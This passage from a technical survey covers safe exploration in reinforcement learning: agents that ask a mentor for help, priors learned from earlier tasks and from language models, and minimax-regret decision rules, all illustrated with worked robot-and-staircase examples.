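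An agent with a dogmatic prior never tries anything new, but here the mentor can try something first, and the agent can then try it too. The designer doesn't have to describe E, because the prior contains a doom copy for every event within the limits, including catastrophes that nobody would recognise at the time.

The protection is weaker for events that are complicated to describe, because their doom copies usually have little weight. If w(E) is one in a million, the designer needs β = 0.99999999 to keep the risk below 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a long period in which the mentor makes every decision. The agent would then begin making decisions with much more weight on the true environment, and therefore on the doom copies.

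The agent doesn't merely imitate the mentor, however high β is. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, heads pays 1 and tails pays 0.5. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. But Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long any of this takes, and computing the policy is intractable except with very simple classes of environments. They also cite Gaskett (2003), who found in experiments that planning for the absolute worst case did more harm than good, so a designer can't simply set β as high as possible.

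### Doing without a prior over environments

Bayesian agents that ask for help need a prior that contains the true environment, or something close to it, and a posterior that they can compute. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that a finite list of environments satisfies both requirements but is unrealistic in many settings, where an agent never sees exactly the same situation twice. They replace the prior over environments with an assumption about similarity, called local generalization. If the mentor's action in situation s′ is right there, it is almost as good in a similar situation s, with a loss of at most a constant L times the distance between s and s′.

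Their agent never observes how dangerous an action was. Its only feedback is what the mentor does when asked. The aim is to keep the total probability of catastrophe close to the mentor's. A small average risk per step isn't enough, because an agent that adds a 0.1% risk at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a catastrophe.

Similarity alone doesn't achieve this. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could certainly avoid one. The agent also needs to know a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of situations on which the policies in the class produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no choices. The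 class "drive up any ramp below some fixed steepness" has a VC dimension of 1, because no policy in it accepts a steep ramp and refuses a gentler one. If the class has a finite VC dimension, the situations must also be somewhat spread out, so that an adversary can't always pick the most awkward ramp. If the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter requirement, an adversary can choose the situations freely, but the ramp class has an infinite Littlestone dimension.

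In the later paper on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues extend the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, in environments with infinitely many states and no resets. They build the agent in three stages, called reductions because each turns a harder problem into an easier one:

- They start with a standard algorithm that predicts the mentor's action and learns the right answer at every step. They make it ask only on a random fraction of steps and learn from those.
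- They add a check for unfamiliar states. Before the agent takes the predicted action, it looks for the nearest recorded state in which the mentor took that same action. If the distance is more than a limit d, the agent asks, does what the mentor does and records the case.
- They prove that any agent that reliably avoids catastrophe in this sense also earns nearly as much as the mentor. A single mistake can cost at most the rest of the run, so regret over T steps is at most T + 1 times the total extra risk.

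Suppose the mentor has driven up a 5° ramp and turned back at a 12° one, and d is 1°. At 5.6° the algorithm predicts that the mentor would drive up, and the robot does so. If the algorithm wrongly makes the same prediction at 11.5°, the nearest ramp that the mentor drove up is 6.5° away, so the robot asks the mentor. The robot can make a mistake on its own only within d of a case where the mentor took the same action, and such a mistake adds at most L · d to the risk. Unlike SafeOpt, the algorithm doesn't need the value of L. It uses a smaller d for longer runs, so the total extra risk tends to zero as the planned run gets longer.

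If n numbers describe each state and the states stay within a bounded region, the regret and the number of requests both grow roughly like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Both grow more slowly than T, so the average regret and the share of steps with a request tend to zero. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for infinite-state environments in which every error is recoverable. By this measure, traps don't slow learning if the agent has a mentor.

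The rate is very slow when n is large. In a run of a million steps, the random requests alone take up about 3% of steps if n = 1 and 53% if n = 10. Reducing that share to a tenth of its value takes a run 10,000 times longer if n = 1 and 10²² times longer if n = 10. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds barely sublinear for large n. They suggest that an initial set of recorded demonstrations could help a great deal, because the agent wouldn't have to cover the whole space with requests.

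Plaut and colleagues describe their agent as having no prior knowledge, but this is true only of the environment. The agent still has to know a class that contains the mentor's policy, which is a realisability condition on the mentor. It also needs a perfect measure of distance between states. If the agent records only its position, local generalization fails at a cliff edge, just as a Lipschitz constant does. In their own example, a spot on an X-ray becomes much more dangerous above 3 mm, so a good encoding would place a 3 mm spot far from a 3.1 mm one. The agent doesn't need to see this encoding, but the distances it uses have to reflect it. Measuring those distances perfectly is equivalent to detecting unfamiliar inputs perfectly, which they acknowledge is a major open problem.

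### Assumptions and guarantees compared

| | Kosoy | Cohen and colleagues (Mentee) | Cohen and Hutter | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | A finite list of MDPs with finitely many states | All computable environments | Any countable class that contains the true one | MDPs with infinitely many states |
| Starting knowledge | Joint prior over environment and mentor | Separate priors over environment and mentor | Separate priors over environment and mentor | A learnable class of mentor policies and a distance between states |
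| Condition on the mentor | Never enters a trap; takes a best action with probability above ε | The prior admits the mentor's policy | The prior admits the mentor's policy | The mentor's actions carry over to similar states |
| When the agent asks | The mentor might never take the intended action | It expects to learn from the mentor | The mentor might beat its worst-case value, or that value is zero | The state is unfamiliar, or at random |
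| Reward | Near the best possible for a patient agent | Eventually at least the mentor's, from the current state | Eventually at least the mentor's, from the current state | Average regret against the mentor tends to zero |
| Safety | Avoids traps unless it discards the true hypothesis | Only while the mentor acts | Probably causes no unprecedented event, if β is high enough for that event | Total extra risk compared with the mentor tends to zero for longer runs |

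Kosoy's result requires the most of the mentor and is the only one that guarantees nearly optimal reward. The reward guarantees for Mentee and the pessimistic agent, like asymptotic optimality, apply from whatever situation the agent has reached. Plaut and colleagues compare separate runs of the agent and the mentor from the same starting state, so an agent that enters a trap the mentor would have avoided has high regret.

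### When the mentor is wrong

A mentor's mistakes do harm directly, because the mentor's actions take effect. A mistake that happens to turn out well can also mislead the agent. Suppose a staircase breaks the robot on one trip in ten, and a careless mentor takes it once without damage. In Kosoy's prior, the mentor never uses the stairs under any hypothesis that makes them a trap, so this trip reduces the probability of all those hypotheses to zero. The robot may then use the stairs freely, and its chance of surviving ten trips is about 35%.

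Adding careless mentors to the prior doesn't solve this problem. The algorithm delegates only if the mentor's probability of choosing the action is exactly zero under some hypothesis. If a careless mentor takes dangerous stairs once in a thousand visits, the probability is positive under every hypothesis, and the robot goes down without asking. To delegate here, the algorithm would need a threshold above zero, which Kosoy's theorem doesn't cover.

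The pessimistic agent handles the lucky trip better. It judges the stairs by what happened on them, and one safe trip reduces the weight of the risky environment relative to a harmless one by only a tenth. If β is high, the risky environment stays in the set and the robot avoids the stairs. However, the theorem about unprecedented events no longer applies to using the stairs, because the mentor has already used them.

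### When the mentor is absent or slow

In all four models, the mentor answers before anything else happens. This is realistic for a surgeon standing next to a surgical robot, but much less so for the backup driver of a car moving at 30 metres per second, which travels 60 metres in the two seconds the driver takes to react. A slow mentor is still useful if the agent can wait safely, but the designer has to know that waiting is safe, and it may not be in the middle of a motorway.

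The theorems limit how many requests the agent makes but not when it makes them. The agent in the Plaut papers asks whenever it meets an unfamiliar state, which may be after years without a request. If the mentor has left by then, the guarantee no longer holds. Plaut and colleagues accept that a mentor may not always be available and would like agents to learn caution from accidents that are bad but not catastrophic. Their example is someone who takes more care with food after serious food poisoning.

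Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising a child. For years, parents try to keep a child in surroundings where it might break an arm but not its neck, until it can judge for itself what is too dangerous to try. Robots could have a similar supervised childhood, but it would prepare them for later hazards only to the extent that those resembled the ones they had already met. The designer would again have to assume that the hazards were similar.

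### Hazards that nobody knows

People avoid many dangers without knowing it because they keep to familiar ways of doing things. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster and yet never carry it out, because it is too complicated to stumble on. This is a good reason to have the agent learn from what mentors do, as well as giving mentors a stop button. If the mentor can recognise every risky action in time, Cohen and colleagues think blocking those actions is the better method, since it interferes least with an otherwise successful agent.

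A mentor does not protect an agent from a hidden danger in the mentor's own routine. Suppose a floor weakens slightly each time someone crosses it and collapses at the thousandth crossing. The mentor crosses it every day, and Kosoy's robot and the agent in the Plaut papers learn to do the same. If β is high enough, the pessimistic agent would treat the thousandth crossing as unprecedented. It would take another route if there were one, but it might also defer to the mentor, who would cross the floor.

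New technology poses a different problem because the mentor may know nothing about it. If an agent asks how to run a new kind of reactor and the mentor guesses, the guarantee from Plaut and colleagues still holds, but it only ensures that the agent does about as well as someone guessing. The pessimistic agent doesn't depend on the mentor's knowledge in the same way, since it avoids sufficiently simple unprecedented events whether or not anyone understands them. But it can't distinguish harmful novelty from useful novelty. Until the mentor tries them, it avoids both a new fuel mixture that would cause an explosion and a new cooling method that would prevent one.

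## Learning a prior from other tasks, data and language models

A mentor can only show a robot what people do while the robot is watching. A company that has run robots in 200 buildings has more evidence, since its records show how often ramps, floors and stairs were dangerous. Its designers can use those records to set the prior for the next building.

### Estimating the prior from earlier tasks

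An agent can learn its prior from earlier tasks, a method statisticians call empirical Bayes. The agent treats each earlier task as one draw from an unknown prior, estimates that prior from the draws, and then applies Bayes' rule to the next task.

Suppose that on average 10% of the ramps in a building are slippery, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points between buildings once the designer has subtracted the variation that comes from testing only a few ramps in each. The Beta distribution with this mean and spread has parameters of about 1 and 9, so the robot starts as if it had already met one slippery ramp and nine safe ones. If the first two ramps in a new building are both slippery, its estimate for the third rises to 3/12, or 25%. If the standard deviation had been only 3 points, the parameters would be about 10 and 89, and the same two ramps would raise the estimate to only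 12%. The records from earlier buildings therefore determine both the robot's first estimate and how quickly new evidence changes it.

With records from only three buildings, the spread might look small by chance, and the robot would then learn too slowly. A more careful designer keeps several candidate priors and updates the weight of each as more tasks come in.

### Meta-Thompson Sampling

Kveton, Konobeev and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Thompson Sampling*, do this for bandits. Their agent, MetaTS, faces a series of bandits, each of which is one task. An unknown "instance prior" generates the success rates of the arms in every task. The agent starts with a "meta-prior", a probability distribution over possible instance priors, and repeats three steps:

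1. It draws one instance prior from its current beliefs.
2. It runs ordinary posterior sampling with that prior until the task ends.
3. It updates the weight of each candidate instance prior according to how well that candidate predicted the task's results.

One of their tests has two arms and two equally weighted candidate priors. Under the first candidate, arm 1's success rate comes from a Beta(6, 2) distribution, with mean 0.75, and arm 2's from a Beta(2, 6), with mean 0.25. The second candidate reverses the arms. Arm 1 is better in about 98.5% of the tasks that the first candidate generates, so an agent that knew the right candidate would hardly need to explore.

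Suppose the agent pulls arm 1 ten times in the first task and gets eight successes. That is about 20 times as likely under the first candidate, whose weight rises from 50% to 95%. Further pulls in the same task add less and less evidence. Even if the agent learned that the arm's success rate was exactly 0.8, the odds would only reach 256 to one, because it would still have seen only one draw for that arm from the instance prior. For the same reason, an agent learns more about the prior from a few tests in each of many buildings than from a thousand tests in one.

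For bandits with normally distributed rewards, Kveton and colleagues bound the regret over m tasks with K arms and n pulls each. The bound is the regret of posterior sampling with the correct prior, plus the extra regret from having to learn the prior. This extra regret grows like Kn²√m, so per task it falls like 1/√m. In experiments with 20 tasks of 200 pulls each, it took only a few tasks for the agent's regret per task to come close to that of an agent that knew the prior from the start. Learning the prior helps less when tasks differ from each other almost as much as the candidate priors do, because the agent then learns little from earlier tasks about the next one.

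The proof requires the agent to pull every arm at least once in every task. This is harmless if the arms are advertisements, but dangerous if they include sending a robot down a staircase. If the robot avoids some staircases, it gets no direct evidence about them, so its beliefs about them depend on the meta-prior and on any links to things it has tried. Kveton and colleagues assume that the agent knows the meta-prior with certainty, although a somewhat wrong one did little harm in their experiments. But if the meta-prior assigns zero probability to instance priors with traps, no number of tasks can correct it.

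*Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (2025) extends the method to MDPs with episodes of fixed length. One version estimates the mean of the shared prior and assumes its spread is known. The other also estimates the spread, then widens the prior to guard against overconfidence after only a few tasks. Both versions learn a prior over the values of actions rather than over environments.

### Training a network across many environments

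A designer can also build a prior into a neural network without writing it down, as Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. The designer repeatedly draws an environment at random, runs a network with a memory for one episode in that environment, resets the memory, and adjusts the network's parameters to improve its results. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the network adapts to a new environment only through its memory.

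The earlier two-armed bandit shows why this leads to Bayesian behaviour. Arm 1 succeeds with probability 0.7 and arm 2 with 0.3, or the other way round. Suppose 1,000 training episodes begin with a pull of arm 1, and 500 come from each hypothesis. The pull succeeds in about 350 episodes from the first hypothesis and 150 from the second. The first hypothesis therefore accounts for 70% of the 500 successes, which is its posterior weight, and a second pull of arm 1 succeeds in 58% of them. The designer doesn't tell the network which hypothesis generated an episode, so the network's best prediction after a success is 0.58, and training moves its prediction towards that number. The network approximates the Bayesian answer without calculating a posterior, because the training episodes already contain the hypotheses in the right proportions.

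The designer therefore sets each environment's prior weight by choosing how often it appears in training. How the network uses this prior depends on what it is trained to do, and Ortega and colleagues describe two options. The network can learn to predict the best action at each step, as supplied by an expert who knows the environment, which leads to posterior sampling. It can also learn from reward alone, which leads to the Bayes-optimal policy.

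The difference matters in the earlier choice between the corridor and the stairs. Suppose the stairs are a trap in 20% of the training buildings. The expert takes them in the other 80%, so a network that learns to predict the expert will take them with probability 0.8 on its first trip in a new building. A network that learns from reward will learn to stay in the corridor, because it gets more reward there on average.

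### How closely trained networks follow Bayes' rule

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on 14 small tasks whose best solutions can be calculated. Ten were prediction tasks and four were two-armed bandits, with 20 steps per episode. After training, the networks behaved almost exactly like Bayes-optimal agents.

The researchers also compared the agents' memories. A Bayes-optimal predictor of coin tosses needs to remember only the number of heads and tails, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave it in the same state. The networks probably stored some unnecessary detail, such as the order of the tosses, but a Bayes-optimal agent could reproduce their computations closely. The results are strong evidence for small tasks, though none of the 14 tasks contained a trap. Mikulik and colleagues warn that in larger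 tasks the network may be unable to represent the best policy, or training may fail to find it.

Later work found similar agreement in Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), a Transformer trained on a mixture of two families of tasks came close to the exact Bayesian prediction, with a squared difference below 0.01 on 1,000 test prompts. *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (2026) proves that another type of network, which compresses the history into a running memory, comes close to the Bayes-optimal predictor with training. *Learning to Infer* (Li and Yang, 2026) calculates that when the number of unknown quantities is fixed, the number of training tasks such methods need grows only polynomially with the number of observations in each task.

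These results concern prediction, and acting is harder. According to *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one pretrained network implements posterior sampling under specific conditions. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) examines whether trained agents fit that description in practice.

Long histories are also a practical problem. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) explains that the computation a Transformer needs grows with the square of the length of its history, and that the early, exploratory part is most at risk of being lost. A robot that inspected the stairs on its first day could then lose the warning while still working in the building.

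A network may also face an environment it was not trained on. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) proves that the posterior concentrates on the true task if the training distribution gives that task positive density. This is the realisability condition again. In an environment that the training distribution excludes, a network is less predictable than an exact Bayesian agent, because its response to an unfamiliar history depends on how it generalises.

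A prior learned from other tasks sometimes generalises well. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that were trained on bandits and then faced bandits in which the opposite arms were best. They still improved with experience, so they can't simply have memorised the training tasks. However, they improved by pulling arms and observing the rewards, which would not help with a trap that ends the run on the first pull.

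No one has settled which environments a general-purpose agent should train on. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* argues that reinforcement learning still lacks a prior that would make pretraining useful across arbitrary MDPs.

### Hazards too rare for the training data

Suppose one building in 1,000 has a staircase that collapses under the robot. The chance that 1,000 randomly chosen training buildings include no such staircase is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 3,000 buildings, it is still about 5%.

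A designer who uses observed frequencies as the prior will give zero weight to a hazard that is missing from the data. Adding one imaginary building with the hazard and one without raises the weight to 1/1,002, which is close to the truth, but a designer can do this only for a hazard they have thought of.

A network may fail to learn about the hazard even if one training building contains it. A fall that reduces the reward by 1 unit in one building lowers the average over 1,000 buildings by 0.001. If rewards vary between buildings with a standard deviation of 0.3, that average has a standard error of about 0.009, so variation between buildings easily hides the loss.

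A robot with the correct prior might still take these stairs, because 0.1% is far below the 10% threshold in the corridor example. But a rare hazard can become likely once the robot sees a warning sign. Suppose cracks are visible in 90% of the buildings with a bad staircase and in 0.1% of the others. When the robot sees cracks, the probability that the staircase is bad rises from 0.1% to 47%, and the robot should stay in the corridor. A network trained on 1,000 buildings without the hazard has seen about one cracked staircase, which held, so if the network learned anything about cracks, it learned that they are harmless.

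Rare hazards also add up. If there are 100 kinds, each present in one building in 1,000, then about 37 kinds will be missing from a training set of 1,000 buildings. The next building has a nearly 4% chance of containing at least one of them. A designer can estimate this chance without knowing what the missing hazards are, by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of training buildings. I. J. Good published this formula in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Here about 37 kinds appear exactly once, which gives 3.7%. The estimate shows how incomplete the training data are, but the robot can't learn from it what to avoid.

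If the designer knows about a hazard, the simplest remedy is to include it in more of the training environments. If 100 of the 1,000 training buildings have a bad staircase, the network can learn what cracks mean. But it will also start with a weight of 10% on the trap instead of 0.1%, unless the designer counts each of those episodes about a hundredth as much as the others. Leaving the weight too high may be acceptable if extra caution does little harm. Some methods go further and choose training environments adversarially.

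Another option is to change how the network treats uncertainty. A Bayes-optimal agent considers only the average return, and acts in an unfamiliar situation as if it knew the probabilities. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) modified the training so that agents in simple decision experiments became sensitive to both the spread of the returns and their own lack of knowledge. Such an agent might hesitate on a strange staircase even if it had never seen one collapse, provided it recognised the staircase as strange.

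### Learned priors for safe optimisation

Earlier tasks can also help a designer choose the assumptions behind SafeOpt, such as the Gaussian process's length scale, which determined how steep a ramp the robot would accept after a single test. Engineers often have to guess the length scale. *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues, 2022) estimates it from data on similar systems.

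One method starts with a standard Gaussian process and tries different length scales and variances. It keeps the settings whose confidence intervals contain the measured values often enough on the earlier tasks, then looks among these for the narrowest intervals. Wide intervals would be safe but make the search very slow.

They then train a more flexible Gaussian process, in which neural networks supply the mean and the kernel. F-PACOH, from *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space*, pulls this learned prior back towards the standard one where the earlier tasks provide little data, so the robot's uncertainty stays high in unfamiliar regions. Finally, SafeOpt or a related algorithm uses the learned prior to search for good settings on the new task.

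Rothfuss and colleagues tested the method on two artificial problems and on a simulated high-precision robot that inspects silicon wafers. For the robot, the earlier data came from 20 tasks with 400 measurements each, and the algorithm had to tune three control settings without causing damaging vibrations. On all three problems, it found good settings much faster than the same algorithms without the learned prior, and it never violated a safety limit.

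The gain in speed is convincing, but the evidence for safety is less conclusive. Each method was run five times on each of at least four new tasks per problem, which makes at least 60 runs over the three problems. Even if the runs were independent, zero violations in 60 would be compatible with a true rate of almost 5% per run. In a much larger test, Fiedler and colleagues found violations in about 4% of runs for SafeOpt with the usual multiplier, so a test of this size could easily miss a similar violation rate.

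The training data also contained no safety violations, because Rothfuss and colleagues collected them by running SafeOpt with conservative settings, to imitate the records a careful engineer would have. The learned prior's predictions of how quickly danger grows outside the safe region are therefore based on safe measurements alone. These predictions were good on new tasks of the same kind, but the researchers acknowledge that the method may fail if there is too little data or if the new task differs systematically from the old ones. For example, if a robot's length scale was learned on rubber ramps, its predictions may be far too confident on polished steel.

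### Language models as priors over actions

A company entering a new field may have no earlier tasks from which to learn a prior, but people have written a great deal about stairs, chemicals and machinery. A language model trained on that text can supply some of the missing knowledge.

Yan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, use a language model to propose actions. The agent describes its situation in words, and the model suggests k actions, usually five. A separate network has learned to estimate the value Q of each action from experience, and the agent chooses among the suggestions with a preference for high values. As k grows, the probability of action a in state s becomes proportional to

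p(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / α),

where p is the language model's probability of suggesting a, and α determines how closely the agent follows the model. The form resembles Bayes' rule, with p as the prior, but this is a prior over actions and not over environments.

The language model's suggestions greatly reduced the experience the agent needed. In a cooking game where the agent had to deliver a salad, a standard algorithm learning from recorded play failed with 12,000 recorded steps and succeeded with 24,000. With the suggestions, about 1,000 steps were enough. The agent also needed learned values to choose well among the suggestions. In a set of household text games, it scored 0.19 when it followed the model's first suggestion and 0.62 when it used the learned values to choose among five. On unseen tasks, the scores were 0.04 and 0.38. These figures come from a 7-billion-parameter model in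 the Qwen-1.5 series, which is now old, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

In one test, Frozen Lake, an agent must cross a grid without falling into holes in the ice. The language model could not solve it alone, but the combined method did, with less experience than standard algorithms needed. Yan and colleagues compare the methods by reward and don't report how often each agent fell in while learning. The game restarts after a fall, so an agent could learn to do well after many falls that would have destroyed a real robot.

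Suppose a language model suggests the stairs 90% of the time and the corridor 10%. Before the robot has learned any values, it chooses between them in these proportions. If it later learns that the stairs are worth 0 and the corridor 0.9, then with α = 0.1 it takes the stairs only about once in 900 decisions. But it has to learn the low value from a fall, its own or someone else's. Until then, it is protected only to the extent that the language model gives the stairs a low probability.

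A short list of suggestions may leave out the robot's safe option. An action that the model suggests 10% of the time is missing from 59% of lists of five. A dangerous action that it suggests 1% of the time appears on about 5% of these lists, and over 100 decisions it will almost certainly appear at least once.

An action prior also leaves out the reason for a suggestion. The model may rarely suggest the stairs either because they are dangerous or because they lead nowhere useful. A robot with a prior over environments can tell these cases apart and work out whether the stairs are worth inspecting.

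### Asking for dynamics or programs

The designer could build a prior over environments by prompting the language model for the probability of a hazard, such as a robot falling on wet stairs. These estimates are useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that events it assigns a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time. In the corridor example, an estimate of 5% when the true probability is 20% leads the robot to go down the stairs.

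Calibration is easy to check for common events but hard to check for rare ones. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 independent hazards a probability of 0.1%, and the true probability is 0.2%. On average two will occur, but there is a 14% chance that none will. A good record on everyday questions is therefore little evidence that a model's probabilities for rare disasters are accurate.

The designer also has to decide how many observations the answer should count as, because the percentage alone doesn't determine this. If the robot watches ten others go down safely, an estimate of 20% falls to 10% under a Beta(2, 8) prior, but only to 19.8% under a Beta(200, 800) prior.

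Alternatively, the language model can write a program that simulates the environment. The program takes the current state and an action and returns the next state, so a planner can test actions in it without risk. The designer can form a prior over environments by collecting many such programs and giving each a weight, which the robot can then update by Bayes' rule. An engineer can also read and correct a program, unlike the parameters of a neural network. For example, if the program has no rule for wet floors, the engineer can add one.

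Suppose 3 of 20 programs include a rule that wet stairs make the robot fall. With equal weights, the prior gives this hazard a probability of 15%, and the robot stays in the corridor. But if the model includes the rule in only 1% of its programs, there is an 82% chance that none of the 20 will include it, and the prior will then give the hazard zero probability. Asking for more programs helps only if the model sometimes generates the rule. The designer can instead ask for ways in which the robot might break. Rare hazards are then more likely to be included, although it is harder to decide how much weight to give them.

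Each program should also leave some probability for outcomes it doesn't predict. If a program predicts every outcome with certainty, a single surprise reduces its weight to zero, even if its rule about wet stairs was correct.

### Whose trial and error?

A learned prior can help a new robot avoid a fall, but usually someone or something had to discover the hazard first, and in a fleet that was other robots. If robots stop sending data when they break, the records will understate the hazard. Suppose robots take the stairs on 1,000 trips, 50 of those trips end in a fall that destroys the robot, and only half of the destroyed robots send a final record. The company then sees 25 falls in 975 recorded trips, or 2.6% instead of 5%. If none of the destroyed robots send a record, the stairs appear safe. The company can correct this by recording every departure and checking which robots return.

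A network can be trained on thousands of simulated falls without breaking anything. However, the programmer determines how dangerous the simulated stairs are, so the programmer needs the knowledge that the network appears to learn. That knowledge may come from physics, which can predict some failures before they happen, or from tests on real stairs.

Language models draw largely on human experience, including accident reports, safety manuals and warnings from people who saw something go wrong. This is an enormous body of trial and error, much of which would be unacceptable to repeat. But how often a hazard appears in text is not a reliable guide to how often it occurs. Newspapers report a staircase collapse many times, while hardly anyone writes about the thousands of uneventful trips on the same kind of staircase. Other dangers are rarely written about because people avoid them by habit.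 A robot could also encounter a new hazard because its weight or wheels differ from anything in the records.

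## Acting on a set of priors instead of one

If a robot has new wheels, its designer may find no records or text that show how likely a staircase is to break it. A Bayes-optimal robot still needs a probability. In the corridor example, the threshold is 10%, so the robot goes down the stairs if the trap probability is 9% and stays in the corridor if it is 11%. If the designer has no reason to prefer 11% to 9%, whether the robot takes the risk depends on a number that nobody can justify.

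Laplace's principle of insufficient reason gives every possibility the same weight, but the result depends on how the designer lists the possibilities. If the list contains only "safe" and "trap", the trap gets a probability of 50% and the robot stays in the corridor. If it contains ten kinds of safe staircase and one kind of trap, the trap gets about 9.1% and the robot goes down.

Some theorists conclude that the agent shouldn't have a single prior in such cases. Under Knightian uncertainty, the agent keeps a set of possibilities and assigns no probabilities to them. It can still use ordinary probabilities where it has good data, for example on how often its wheels slip, but it needs a decision rule that works without probabilities for the rest.

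### Maximin and minimax regret

The maximin rule picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across the set, and that value is called the maximin value. Minimax regret picks the policy with the lowest worst-case regret. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) traces maximin to Abraham Wald and minimax regret to Leonard Savage.

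The rules disagree if the robot can also inspect the stairs at a cost of 0.01, as in the earlier example.

| Action | Value if the stairs are safe | Value if they are a trap | Worst value | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Stairs at once | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Inspect first | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

A maximin robot and a minimax-regret robot both avoid the trap, but only the minimax-regret robot checks whether there is one. The maximin robot takes the corridor without inspecting, because inspecting would lower its worst-case value from 0.9 to 0.89, and maximin gives no weight to the 0.09 it would gain if the stairs were safe. The minimax-regret robot inspects because it then loses only 0.01 in either environment, compared with the best policy for that environment.

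Maximin also fails when the set includes an environment where no action helps, such as a building with no power where every action is worth 0. Every action then has a worst-case value of 0, so maximin can't choose between the corridor and a staircase that may destroy the robot. Regret in that building is 0 whatever the robot does, so minimax regret still recommends inspecting. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues use regret for this reason in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

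### The least favourable prior

Minimax regret doesn't need a prior, but an agent that follows it often behaves as if it had one. In the corresponding game, Nature picks a prior to maximise the agent's Bayesian regret, while the agent picks a policy to minimise it. Neither sees the other's choice. Nature's best choice is called the least favourable prior.

Suppose the robot can't inspect the stairs, and Nature gives the trap environment a weight of p. The corridor then has a Bayesian regret of 0.1 × (1 − p), and the stairs have 0.9 × p. A Bayes-optimal robot picks whichever is lower, so Nature does best by making them equal at p = 0.1, where both are 0.09. The robot can limit its expected regret to 0.09 in either environment by taking the stairs with probability 0.1 and the corridor with probability 0.9. Its expected regret is then 0.9 × 0.1 in the safe environment and 0.1 × 0.9 in the trap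 environment.

*Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (Androulakis and Dimitrakakis, 2014) described such a game for MDPs. Kleine Buening's group later proved that the two numbers are always equal for a finite set of MDPs with finitely many states and actions, a fixed horizon and a known reward function, so a minimax-regret policy is also Bayes-optimal for the least favourable prior. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues, 2024) extends the equality to infinite sets of environments, provided that the environment's parameters form a compact space (roughly, a bounded one that includes its edges) and each policy's regret is bounded and changes continuously with the parameters. Regret can change discontinuously near a cliff. If a robot always drives forward three metres, its regret jumps when the cliff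 edge moves from just beyond three metres to just under three metres away.

The converse doesn't hold, as Kleine Buening and colleagues emphasise. At p = 0.1, the corridor, the stairs and every random choice between them are all Bayes-optimal, but only taking the stairs with a 10% chance guarantees a regret of 0.09. An agent that knows the least favourable prior may therefore pick a policy with a much higher worst-case regret.

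A designer might not want that guarantee anyway. A robot that always takes the corridor has a worst-case regret of 0.1. The random policy lowers this by only 0.01, and it gives the robot a one-in-ten chance of going down stairs that may destroy it. If the robot can inspect, it does not need to take this gamble, and every trap probability that makes inspecting worthwhile is least favourable.

Without inspection, the least favourable prior sets the trap's probability at the threshold where the robot is indifferent. That threshold depends only on the payoffs, so the prior is not an estimate of how likely the trap is. In Kosoy's pair of environments, where each action is fatal in one of the two, the least favourable prior gives each environment a probability of one half.

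Kleine Buening and colleagues computed worst-case priors for several problems. For a two-armed bandit with a discount factor of 0.9, the worst prior was roughly Beta(0.8, 0.8) for each arm, which is close to the uniform Beta(1, 1) but puts slightly more weight on very high and very low success rates. The worst prior changed with the discount factor and the number of arms, so no single "ignorant" prior is the worst for every problem.

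They also compared minimax policies with policies that were Bayes-optimal for a uniform prior. On sets of 16 MDPs, the minimax policy had clearly lower worst-case regret, as expected, since it is chosen to minimise that regret. A test on an infinite class of five-state MDPs is more informative because the algorithm is not guaranteed to find the minimax policy there. They evaluated three policies under six priors, and the approximate minimax policy was the most robust overall.

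### Training environments chosen to maximise regret

The frequency of each training environment acts as its prior weight, so a designer who keeps choosing environments in which a network has high regret is searching for the least favourable prior. Dennis and colleagues call the general problem unsupervised environment design. The developer leaves some features of the environment open, such as the positions of walls, and an algorithm sets them during training.

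Setting an environment's parameters at random corresponds to the principle of insufficient reason, and rarely produces anything as structured as a maze. Letting an adversary set them to minimise the agent's reward corresponds to maximin. The adversary tends to wall off the goal completely, so the agent learns nothing.

The PAIRED method adds a second agent, the antagonist. A generator builds an environment, and both agents try it. The generator and the antagonist each receive a reward equal to the antagonist's score minus the main agent's. An impossible maze gives both agents the same score, so the generator gets no reward for it. If faster solutions also score higher, the generator gets the most reward for the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the main agent can't. As the main agent improves, the generator has to build harder mazes.

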